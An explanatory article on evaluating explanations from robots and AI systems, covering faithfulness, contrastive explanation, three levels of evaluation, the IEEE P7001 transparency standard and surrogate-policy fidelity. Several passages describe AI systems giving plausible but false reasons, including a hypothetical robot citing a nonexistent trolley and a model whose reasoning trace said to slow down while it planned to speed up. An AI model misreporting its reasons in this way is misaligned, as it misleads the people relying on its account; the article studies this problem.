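# Evaluating explanations from robots and AI systems: levels of testing and contrastive explanation

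## What a robot's explanation is and how it can fail

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an explanation is information given to a person about why a system did what it did. The field that builds and tests such explanations is called explainable AI. It flourished in the era of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, and then slowed. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traced its revival to evidence that people were not using AI systems because of ethical concerns or distrust. Miller treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and quotes the philosopher David Lewis, for whom explaining an event means giving "some information about its causal history". An image classifier's explanation concerns an output computed from data, whereas a robot has to explain actions it takes towards a goal in a place it shares with people. Marfil,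 Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, treat this "goal-driven" explanation as a separate problem from "data-driven" explanation.

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building leaves the loading bay at ten past six one evening and turns into the longer of two corridors. A porter asks why. The robot took this route because its map lists the fire door in the short corridor as locked from six.

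The robot could answer, "Because it got me closer to the goal." That is true, but the porter already knew it. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) uses this reply as an example of what an explanation must not be, because people who ask why want knowledge that they think the system has and they lack. The robot could also answer, "Because a cleaning trolley was blocking the short corridor." The porter would understand this at once and probably believe it, but there was no trolley. Or it could answer, "Because my map has the fire door in the short corridor locked after six." The porter, who knows that someone removed the lock last week, could then have the map corrected.

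In this exchange, the fact is what happened, which is the robot's turn into the long corridor. The foil is the alternative the person has in mind when asking, here the short corridor. The listener, whom research papers call the "explainee", is the person who receives the explanation. Selection is choosing which few of the many contributing causes to mention. The parcel's address and the floor plan also helped to produce the turn, and the robot was right to leave them out. A contrastive explanation is an answer that cites what made the difference between fact and foil.

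Listeners often don't name the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Fox and colleagues note that "why did you do that?" frequently means "I would have done something else". *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) makes the foil explicit by handling questions of the form "Why A rather than B?". According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), if the listener names no alternative, the foil is by default every other plan the robot could have followed.

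### Faithfulness, intelligibility and usefulness

The trolley answer fails on faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the action. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons given with it are the real ones. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge would have been better off with no explanation.

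A faithful explanation can be wrong about the world. The door in the example is unlocked, but the door answer is still faithful, because the outdated map entry did make the robot take the long way round. A faithful explanation of a mistaken decision has to reproduce the mistake, which is why this one helped the porter.

A robot's designers can easily have a language model put the robot's reasons into words, but *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) warns that such models often lack information about the robot's internal state and produce fluent, ungrounded text instead. There is no settled way to detect this, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers measure an explanation's faithfulness to that process through proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models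 with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the results vary between tasks and models.

All three of the robot's answers were intelligible. If the robot printed its search log instead, its answer would be faithful but unintelligible. Many planning programs choose actions by minimising an estimated distance to the goal, which they compute on a simplified version of the problem. Fox and colleagues point out that a sentence about that estimate would be accurate but use the wrong vocabulary for a human listener.

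How useful an explanation is depends on who hears it and what they plan to do next. The goal answer is useless to the porter, but an engineer who suspects that the robot has lost its destination might find it useful. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. A program explains its decisions by highlighting words in a text. When a decision is correct, it highlights random content words, and when a decision is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, and they do better at their task, even though the highlights misreport the program's reasoning every time. So if people in an experiment perform better with an explanation, that is evidence that the explanation helps them, but not that it is true.

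A robot's explanation can also be partly right. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from a home-assistance robot and scored separately whether each one contained the root cause and whether it contained anything false. An explanation had to pass both checks to count as accurate. A delivery robot that correctly blamed a locked door but also wrongly blamed a trolley would fail.

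### When a system needs to explain itself

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as a system's ability to explain itself, or to present what it does, "in understandable terms to a human". Read literally, this requires an explanation to be intelligible but not faithful, so a robot that always said it turned to avoid a trolley would qualify even when there was no trolley. Miller uses a stricter definition by Biran and Cotton, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An explanation that cites an obstacle that was not there fails this definition because it does not help the observer understand why the robot turned.

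Doshi-Velez and Kim's own argument needs the stricter reading, in which an explanation must show the reasoning the system actually used. Designers want a system to be safe, fair and respectful of privacy as well as good at its task, but they often cannot turn those goals into something a computer can measure. For example, no one can list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass. Training cannot make up for criteria missing from the specification, and test scores cannot reveal that they are missing. But a person who can see the system's actual reasoning can check it against those criteria.

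Doshi-Velez and Kim call the hole incompleteness, and they distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can put a number on the error and calculate with it. Incompleteness leaves a bias of unknown size. They describe several ways in which it arises:

- Scientists want knowledge from a model, and no one can fully state what would count as knowledge.
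- A complex system can fail in more situations than its makers can enumerate.
- A model may discriminate in a way that nobody thought to forbid.
- A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Two goals such as privacy and accuracy may conflict, with the terms of the trade unknown.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reached much the same conclusion and retold a medical case, first described by Caruana and colleagues, that shows how hard such a gap can be to notice. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. The model's accuracy on past patients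 did not reveal the problem, but examining what it had learned about asthma did.

By the same logic, Doshi-Velez and Kim say that some systems need no explanation, such as advertisement servers, postal-code sorters and aircraft collision avoidance. The first two are presumably exempt because their errors do little harm. Collision avoidance must be exempt for their other reason, which is that engineers have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that people trust it even though it is imperfect. If testing has covered what matters, people would learn little more from an explanation.

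The exemption covers only the conditions in which a system was validated, so a delivery robot with two uneventful years in one office building would have to be validated again in a hospital. The argument also treats explanation only as a way to check a system. Fox and colleagues add teamwork as a motive, because people who work alongside a machine need to know why it proposes something they would not do, even when the machine is right. The motive for an explanation affects how to test it. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the tests into three levels: real users on real tasks, people on simplified tasks, and formal measures without people.

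### What different robots have to explain from

A robot can only give reasons that its machinery makes available. Three kinds of controller, the part that decides what the robot does next, are common in the research, and they provide very different material for explanations.

**A planner** searches a model of the world for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. People write the model, which lists each action's preconditions (what it requires beforehand), its effects and often its cost. By convention the model describes what is possible and contains no advice on how to search, so a person can read it without knowing how the planner works. Fox and colleagues see it as rich material for explanations, which can cite a failed precondition (the door is locked), a comparison of costs, or a link between two steps. In one of their examples, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current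 through a transformer early in the afternoon. The step looked pointless, but it secured the supply for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure the network. The planner also produces an execution trace, a record of what it observed and did at each moment. The question "why can't you do that?" is harder to answer, because the reason may be that an exhaustive search found no way, and such a search is very hard to condense into a short argument.

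**A policy learned by trial and reward** comes with no such list of reasons. A policy is the rule that maps a robot's situation to its next action, and in reinforcement learning the robot acquires it by acting, receiving a numerical reward and adjusting. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard machinery. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A common method, Q-learning, updates the estimate after every step:

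$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new situation. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. The robot then picks the action with the highest value.

Those values show which action scored highest but not why. Suppose the delivery robot loses one point for every ten metres and fifty points for a collision. Ignoring discounting, the short corridor, which is 40 metres long with a 12 percent chance of a collision, is worth −4 − 6 = −10 points. The long one, which is 80 metres with a 1 percent chance, is worth −8 − 0.5 = −8.5. The robot takes the long corridor because −8.5 is higher than −10, but these totals don't explain the choice to the porter. Reward decomposition, one of the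 methods in Saulières's survey, keeps the components separate, which shows that the long corridor loses four more points for distance but 5.5 fewer for collision risk. Other methods show which features of the situation influenced the choice, or fit a causal model to work out what would have changed it. A method may explain a single action, a stretch of behaviour or the whole policy.

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe how two current models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are built. A large model pretrained on images and text, called the backbone, turns the camera images and the instruction into internal numerical codes. A smaller module, the action expert, starts from random noise and uses those codes to reshape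 it into a short run of movements. Neither part holds a list of preconditions or costs. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, concede that methods for interpreting such networks fall far short of what classical robotics offers with its explicit models of motion and control.

An explanation can draw on the network's internal activity. Häon and colleagues found patterns in it that correspond to notions such as speed and direction, and showed that altering them alters the robot's behaviour. Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted the instruction, copied pieces of the original activity back into the corrupted run, and measured how the predicted movement changed. The two networks they tested reacted strongly when the instruction was missing or when "left" became "right", but comparatively little when it named an object that was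 not in the scene. For these networks, "Because you asked for the mug" may therefore be a wrong explanation, even though it sounds safe. Such evidence bears directly on faithfulness, but it is useful to engineers and not to a porter.

The other source is text. Some models write a reasoning trace, a passage presented as their reasoning, before they act. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Parada (2025) describes a robot that is told to sort laundry by colour and first writes that white clothes go in the white bin and the rest in the black one. Parada presents this as making the robot's decisions more transparent, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises a successor that "can explain its approach while performing an action". However, the text may not be the reason for the movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter,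 Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. When they edited a cyclist into a driving scene, one model wrote that it should slow down but planned a path that sped up. On about 20,000 ordinary scenes, an AI judge rated 43 percent of that model's traces consistent overall, and another version trained for consistency reached 61 percent. Even a consistent trace is weak evidence that the text guided the movement, because the network may compute the movement without using the text.

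Many robots combine controllers. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a high-level model that plans the steps of a task and hands the movements to a vision-language-action model, so a good account of the plan may not explain why the arm knocked over a glass. Love and colleagues tested a robot with a task planner and four skills, including navigation and a pizza recommender. They gave each of these five components an explainer with its own technique, and a selector routed each question to one of the explainers. People ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen rather than why its pose estimation failed, and most could not know that it estimates its pose.

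### Readable systems and explanations made afterwards

Lipton divides the ways of understanding a model into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A transparent model can be understood directly. In the strictest sense, this means a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step after the decision and need not reveal how the model works.

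Both approaches are popular in robotics. Of the methods Saulières reviews for making a whole policy readable, 54 learn the policy in a readable form from the start, such as rules, a decision tree or a short program. Another 34 keep the opaque policy in control of the robot and train a readable model to imitate it. The explanation then describes the imitation rather than the policy the robot follows. A decision tree that matches the policy in busy corridors may differ from it in an empty one, where nobody has compared them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticizes such methods for typically offering no formal way to evaluate how closely the explanation matches the real policy, or whether it holds in unfamiliar situations.

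Post-hoc text carries a greater risk. Lipton discusses a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned to act and another learned to explain the first model's strategy in words. The second model was trained on human players' explanations, so it learned what a person would say in that position. Its explanations can be plausible but unrelated to why the first model acted as it did. Lipton adds that the same may be true of people, who may use different processes to make decisions and to justify them.

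This probably makes readable models the obvious choice for small problems, but they lose the advantage as they grow. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers thought the weights directly showed what the model relied on, until later experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to apply the same tests of faithfulness to supposedly readable models as to explanations made afterwards.

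## Three levels of evaluation and the schemes that followed

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that researchers usually defended an explanation method in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a class of models, such as lists of rules, interpretable and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it", which leaves open questions such as whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

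### One explanation at three levels

Suppose researchers want to test the delivery robot's answer to the porter, "Because my map has the fire door in the short corridor locked after six."

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its real users on the real task, here with working porters in their own building. Over several weeks, the robot would give its reasons on some evenings and not on others, and the researchers would count how many wrong map entries the porters found and corrected. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with a demanding baseline, how well people do the task when another person explains. They also allow a shorter or partial version of the task, which makes it easier to recruit participants, as long as those participants are still experts. A good result is strong evidence because the trial measures what the robot's owners want. But such trials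 are slow and expensive, the number of porters in a building is limited, and the result may not carry over to a hospital. A bad result would also be hard to interpret, because the porters might have misunderstood the answer, disbelieved it, or been too busy to report the door.

In human-grounded evaluation, people who need no special expertise do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The researchers could show a few hundred online volunteers a floor plan, give half of them the robot's answer, and ask everyone which corridor the robot will take at half past five and at half past six. This is forward simulation, in which a person uses an explanation to predict what the system will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest asking people what would have to change for the system to decide differently, or having them pick the better of two explanations. Volunteers are cheaper and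 easier to find than experts, and a simplified task lets researchers vary one thing at a time, such as how long people have to read, so this level suits general questions about explanations. Ideally, the score does not depend on whether the system's decision was right. The robot's map is out of date, but a volunteer who predicts that it will take the long corridor at half past six has still understood the robot. The experiment can't show whether a porter in the middle of a shift would do anything about the door.

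Functionally-grounded evaluation scores an explanation by a formal measure, without testing it on people. A program could change the map entry to "unlocked", run the planner again and check that the robot now takes the short corridor. It could also count the causes in the answer. It could do this for ten thousand routes overnight, without anyone having to recruit participants or apply for ethical approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level mainly for types of explanation that have already done well in experiments with people. They also accept it for methods that are too immature for a trial, and where experiments on people would be unethical. Once researchers have chosen a measure, improving the score is an ordinary optimisation problem. This is convenient but risky, because the score doesn't measure whether the porter knows which door the robot means, and researchers can raise it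 without helping anyone.

### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. They take this from the rest of machine learning, where researchers who build a game-playing program should show that it wins games, and those who invent a general method should show that it works on many different problems. A team that says its explanations help porters should therefore test them with porters, or at least with people on a closely related task. If a team claims only to produce shorter explanations of a type already known to work, a formal score is enough.

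The cheaper levels are only useful if they are connected to real use, and Doshi-Velez and Kim left three questions about those connections open:

- Which formal measures are the best stand-ins for which real applications?
- What must a simplified task keep from the real one?
- What should researchers take into account when they choose a formal measure of quality?

They proposed to look for answers in data. Imagine a matrix with a row for every real task and a column for every explanation method. Each cell holds how well people did that task with that method. One cell might record how much a shallow decision tree helped American doctors to identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Researchers could then use matrix factorisation, a technique familiar from film recommendations, to give each task $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$ and each method $j$ a list $v_j$, chosen so that multiplying them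 roughly reproduces the known results:

$$M_{ij} \approx u_i \cdot v_j$$

The same multiplication predicts results for pairs that nobody has tried. The numbers come without labels, so researchers would have to work out what they stand for. If one number were high for bedside decisions and power-plant alarms but low for genetics research, they could reasonably guess that it stands for time pressure.

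Each known cell, however, requires a trial in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared collections of problems, with experts employed to judge the methods, and admitted that this would be expensive. In the meantime, they listed factors they expected to matter, which researchers could test one by one in cheaper experiments.

Some of these factors are features of the task. A porter needs a local explanation, which covers one decision, while someone checking the robot for bias needs a global one, which covers its general behaviour. The time the listener has and the part of the problem the designers failed to specify should also matter. So should the listener's expertise, since an expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms familiar facts rather than a smaller one.

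Other factors belong to the explanation itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim call its basic units cognitive chunks, and ask what form they take, how many there are, whether they are organised into larger units, how they interact, and how well people cope with any uncertainty in them. "A locked door" is one chunk to the porter, but the same fact might take up hundreds of entries in the robot's log, so a measure that counts items would depend heavily on what the researchers counted as one item.

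### Whether the cheap tests predict the expensive ones

Some formal differences do matter to people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations of a system that classified artificial time series. They chose the data so that participants could not use prior knowledge or visual intuition, and made the explanations 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct. People predicted the system's output less accurately at 70 and 55 percent than at 100. However, they did no worse at 55 than at 70, and the difference between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. A team that raised correctness from 85 to 100 percent would improve its formal score, but would have little reason, based on this experiment, to claim that people would understand the system better.

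The results are worse for measures of counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared the usual automated measures with people's ratings and found mostly small correlations that varied a lot between datasets. Even the best statistical models combining the measures accounted for only a limited part of the variation in ratings, and many got worse as the researchers added more measures.

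*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) made a similar comparison with analysts in a high-stakes setting. The explanations used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. After the researchers controlled for case difficulty, the size of the prediction error, and the analysts' experience and expertise, none of the standard formal criteria was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that used fewer features were associated with lower confidence, which is evidence against using brevity as a proxy for intelligibility.

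These last two comparisons are weaker evidence against formal measures than they look, because they test those measures against people's opinions. An analyst whose confidence falls after reading an explanation may have noticed a real problem. Baer and colleagues' test is more informative because a prediction about a system is either right or wrong.

But even a good test of prediction may not show how well explanations work on the job. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites earlier research on teams of people and AI systems, which warned that neither people's ratings nor their scores on tests of understanding predict well how explanations will work for the team. If that holds generally, results from the volunteers with the floor plan are an unreliable guide to how well the explanations will work for the porters, and a formal score validated only on the volunteers is even less reliable.

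### Sorting tests by what they measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels specify who takes part in a test but not which quality it measures. Choosing the nicer of two explanations and predicting the robot's next turn are both human-grounded tasks, although someone can like an explanation and still predict badly. A more realistic trial does not always answer more questions. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that success with users cannot establish faithfulness. For the delivery robot, changing the map entry and rerunning the planner gives better evidence of faithfulness than a months-long trial with the porters.

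*A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) objects that researchers could use tests from all three levels and still not know whether an explanation achieved what people wanted it for, or why it failed. The paper starts instead from models of how explaining is supposed to work. A system provides information, the information helps someone understand the system, and that understanding helps to satisfy what the paper calls desiderata, such as fairer decisions or better work. Each step has its own tests. In the fire door example, they would check whether the robot's statement is accurate and clear, whether the porter now realises that the robot goes by its map, and whether anyone corrects the map.

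Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. People may be satisfied with accurate information and still not understand the system, and follow-up questions can show that people who say they understand it don't. Researchers who measure only a final outcome, such as trust, would count an explanation as a success even if it increased trust only by making a decision look justified. Speith and Langer therefore recommend testing all three steps, which would also make a failed trial with porters easier to interpret. If the porters understood the map problem but didn't report it, the researchers should look at the reporting procedure before they rewrite the explanation.

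Their scheme can be combined with the older one. Speith and Langer crossed their three steps with a simple division between tests with and without people, and looked for examples of each combination in an existing review. They found none that measured desiderata without people. They present this finding as preliminary, but it is plausible, since a formula alone probably couldn't show that a porter's work had improved.

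*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) divides the subject more finely, into twelve properties of an explanation. It calls them the Co-12 properties because each name begins with "Co".

| Group | Property | What researchers assess |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Faithfulness to the system |
| | Completeness | How much of the system's behaviour the explanation covers |
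| | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | How well it answers "why not?" or "what if?" |
| | Covariate complexity | Whether people can understand its concepts and how they interact |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its size |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
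| User | Context | Its relevance to the listener's needs and expertise |
| | Coherence | Its fit with what people already know and believe |
| | Controllability | Whether the listener can correct it or interact with it |

The robot's false answer about a cleaning trolley would do well on compactness and coherence but fail on correctness. Separating these properties is useful because researchers often measure only one. Of the papers that Nauta and colleagues examined, 73 measured exactly one of the twelve properties quantitatively, often coherence, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Nauta and colleagues advise researchers to cover as many properties as they can, but this produces a profile, not a ranking. Completeness conflicts with compactness, for example, so someone has to decide how much of each the listener needs.

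The same review collects serious arguments for formal tests. Experiments with users tend to favour simple explanations that match expectations over ones that better reflect a complicated network. People also cannot tell whether a strange explanation is a failure of the explanation method or an accurate account of a strange model. Results from user studies are rarely replicable or even comparable. A formal test of correctness avoids many of these problems, but it should not be presented as a test of understanding.

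### Trust, robustness and efficiency in robot studies

Robotics researchers have tended to sort evaluations by the practical effects they measure. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers about robots and robot-like virtual characters that reveal their inner workings through speech, text, movement or images. It found three main kinds of measurement. Trust covers how willing people are to accept a robot's decision or plan and how confident they are about its inner workings. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Robustness is how well the person and robot avoid failures during the interaction, and researchers often measure it by counting how many times the two reach their goal. Efficiency is how quickly they reach it.

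Explanations improved robustness in ten of the eleven papers that tested it statistically, trust in nine of ten, and efficiency in only three of seven. No paper found a statistically significant harm. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that explanations may prevent mistakes but use up the time this saves, because the robot has to give them and the person has to take them in. However, there were few efficiency studies, and they used different robots and tasks.

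The nine-out-of-ten result for trust is less impressive than it sounds, because another eight papers measured trust without any statistical test and higher trust is not good in itself. Users need calibrated trust, which is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. Wachowiak and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes a correct decision for a bad reason. An explanation that reveals the reason should lower the user's trust, so a good explanation would count as a failure in a study where only increases in trust counted as success.

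Wachowiak and colleagues use a broader scheme that separates the quality of an explanation's content, its effects, its faithfulness, and whether the robot gave it when someone needed it. They also warn that an explanation can improve one outcome while worsening another. If a robot explains itself so that a person can check its decisions, the work should take longer but contain fewer errors. Many existing questionnaires come from research on systems that classify medical images or assess loans, and they barely cover whether a robot interrupted someone at a bad moment.

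### A standard for transparency

A buyer or an accident investigator needs to know what a robot can explain, but may be unable to run an experiment. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) developed a standard for this purpose. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described the draft, and the institute published the final version in March 2022 as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022).

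The draft distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An assessor grades a system separately for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield and colleagues summarise the requirements on robots for two of the groups as follows.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
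| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of the plain manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

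For investigators, each level includes the ones below it, but for users it need not, because a designer can provide a "why" function without a manual. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so "compliant" on its own means very little. Winfield and colleagues want manufacturers to publish all the grades and to choose their targets by assessing ethical risks. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company planning a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides against a "why" function because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. The company still requires a log of high-level decisions in case of an accident.

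To make transparency testable, the drafters reduced each level to a feature that is either present or absent, but a feature can be present without meeting the standard's own definition of transparency. That definition requires honest information about the causes of an action, which would rule out the trolley answer. The level 3 requirement, as Winfield and colleagues summarise it, is for a function that gives the user an explanation, so an assessor could pass a robot without checking whether the explanation is faithful. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered such functions beyond the state of the art. Now that a language model can easily supply fluent reasons, the presence of a "why" function is much weaker evidence of transparency. Level 4, which is meant for investigators, is probably more useful for checking faithfulness, because the robot would have to log its reasons as well as its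 decisions.

The standard can also help researchers define what they are testing. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment that used the standard to create a "transparency" condition, in which the robot gave more and better information, supported by gestures and signs in the room.

### How many studies test with people

Most papers on explainable AI do not include a human-grounded test. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 mentioned human testing or feedback in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original total, included tests of the method with people.

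That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" next to a word such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview", but did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have counted as having no human testing. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7 percent. Nauta and colleagues read the papers in their sample and found a higher percentage. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, 22 percent included a user study. Only 23 percent of those studies used experts in the relevant field, so application-grounded evaluation appeared in about one paper in twenty. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing.

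Many of the existing tests are poor. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others recruited students to judge tools meant for pilots or doctors. Some simply asked participants whether they found the system explainable, or compared its explanations with an alternative full of grammatical or logical mistakes. Some of the 109 relevant papers without human tests argued that their systems were explainable by design and so did not need them.

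Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024), in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 22 papers and found that 11 proposed a way to evaluate the explanations. The share across the field is probably lower, because they selected the papers with a quality checklist that gave credit for evaluating explanations. Eighteen of the 22 ran their experiments only in simulation.

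## Tests without people: whether the stated reason matches the decision

Researchers can score an explanation without recruiting participants by measuring its length, or by counting how often a simplified model of the robot's policy picks the same action as the policy. They can also change the cause that the explanation cites and check whether the robot's action changes. Length is the easiest to measure but the least useful for checking whether the stated reason is the real one.

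### Length and agreement

A program measures length, or sparsity, by counting the causes in a sentence, the features in a list or the branches of a decision tree. A shorter explanation leaves less to check, but it can be as false as the answer about the cleaning trolley. What counts as short also depends on the reader. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports training decision trees to imitate neural networks, and describes trees of under 1,000 nodes as relatively small. That size suited the paper's purpose, which was to have another program prove things about the trees, such as that one would never lose a toy version of the game Pong, but a porter would not read a tree that large.

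Some methods leave an opaque policy in control of the robot and explain a readable model that imitates it. Fidelity, which matters for these methods, is the share of tested situations in which the model chooses the same action as the policy.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy is a neural network, and engineers test two stand-ins for it in 100 situations. In 95 of them, nobody is in the way and the network drives on. In the other five, someone steps out of a doorway and the network brakes. One stand-in has a single rule, "drive on". The other brakes whenever anything moves, so it also brakes for a shadow or a swinging door in 15 of the 95 harmless situations. The robot loses one point for braking unnecessarily and 50 for hitting someone.

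| Stand-in | Agrees in harmless situations | Agrees in dangerous situations | Fidelity | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 95% | 250 |
| Brake for any movement | 80 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 85% | 15 |

"Drive on" is the better account of the network when judged by fidelity. An inspector who relied on it would predict the robot's action correctly 95 times in 100 and would conclude that the robot never brakes for people.

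Bastani and colleagues deal with this by weighting each situation $s$ by how much the worst available action would cost there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is Q-learning's estimate of future reward, and $V(s)$ is that estimate for the action the network itself would choose. In the example, the weight is 1 in a harmless situation and 50 in a dangerous one. Bastani and colleagues also proved that ranking two stand-ins by plain agreement can put them in the wrong order. In the problem they constructed, a stand-in that disagrees with the original policy in only a tiny share of steps earns no reward, while one that disagrees often earns almost all of it.

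The weights come from the network's estimates, so a danger that the network has not learned to recognise will probably get a low weight. They also reward a stand-in for performing well, which does not guarantee that it behaves like the network. If a stand-in avoids collisions that the real robot would cause, it is a worse explanation of the robot even though it drives better. *MoËT* (2019), which also extracts trees from neural policies, reports a stand-in's reward separately from its fidelity.

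Even perfect agreement would not show that the stand-in and the policy base their decisions on the same information. For example, the rule "take the long corridor after six" matches the delivery robot's behaviour every evening, but the robot is following an entry in its map, and the difference would go unnoticed until someone changed that entry.

### What researchers learned from heat maps

Research on heat maps, or saliency maps, showed why such changes are needed. These maps colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output, and researchers often judged them by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks. The first replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraws the map. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and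 compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that stays the same in these checks cannot be showing what the network learned.

Simple gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Maps from some other methods could mislead a viewer, because the outline of a bird stayed visible after randomisation even though the maps' signed values no longer correlated with the original ones.

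Passing these checks shows only that a map depends on the network, and even a failure can be hard to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. The original check is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applied it to the maps of a new image classifier.

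Researchers could more easily invent explanations for game-playing agents, because they could match a heat map to a whole sequence of behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about such agents that used heat maps as evidence, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They tested such hypotheses by changing the state of the game. Blurring or masking pixels, the usual way to make the maps, can produce a picture that the game never would.

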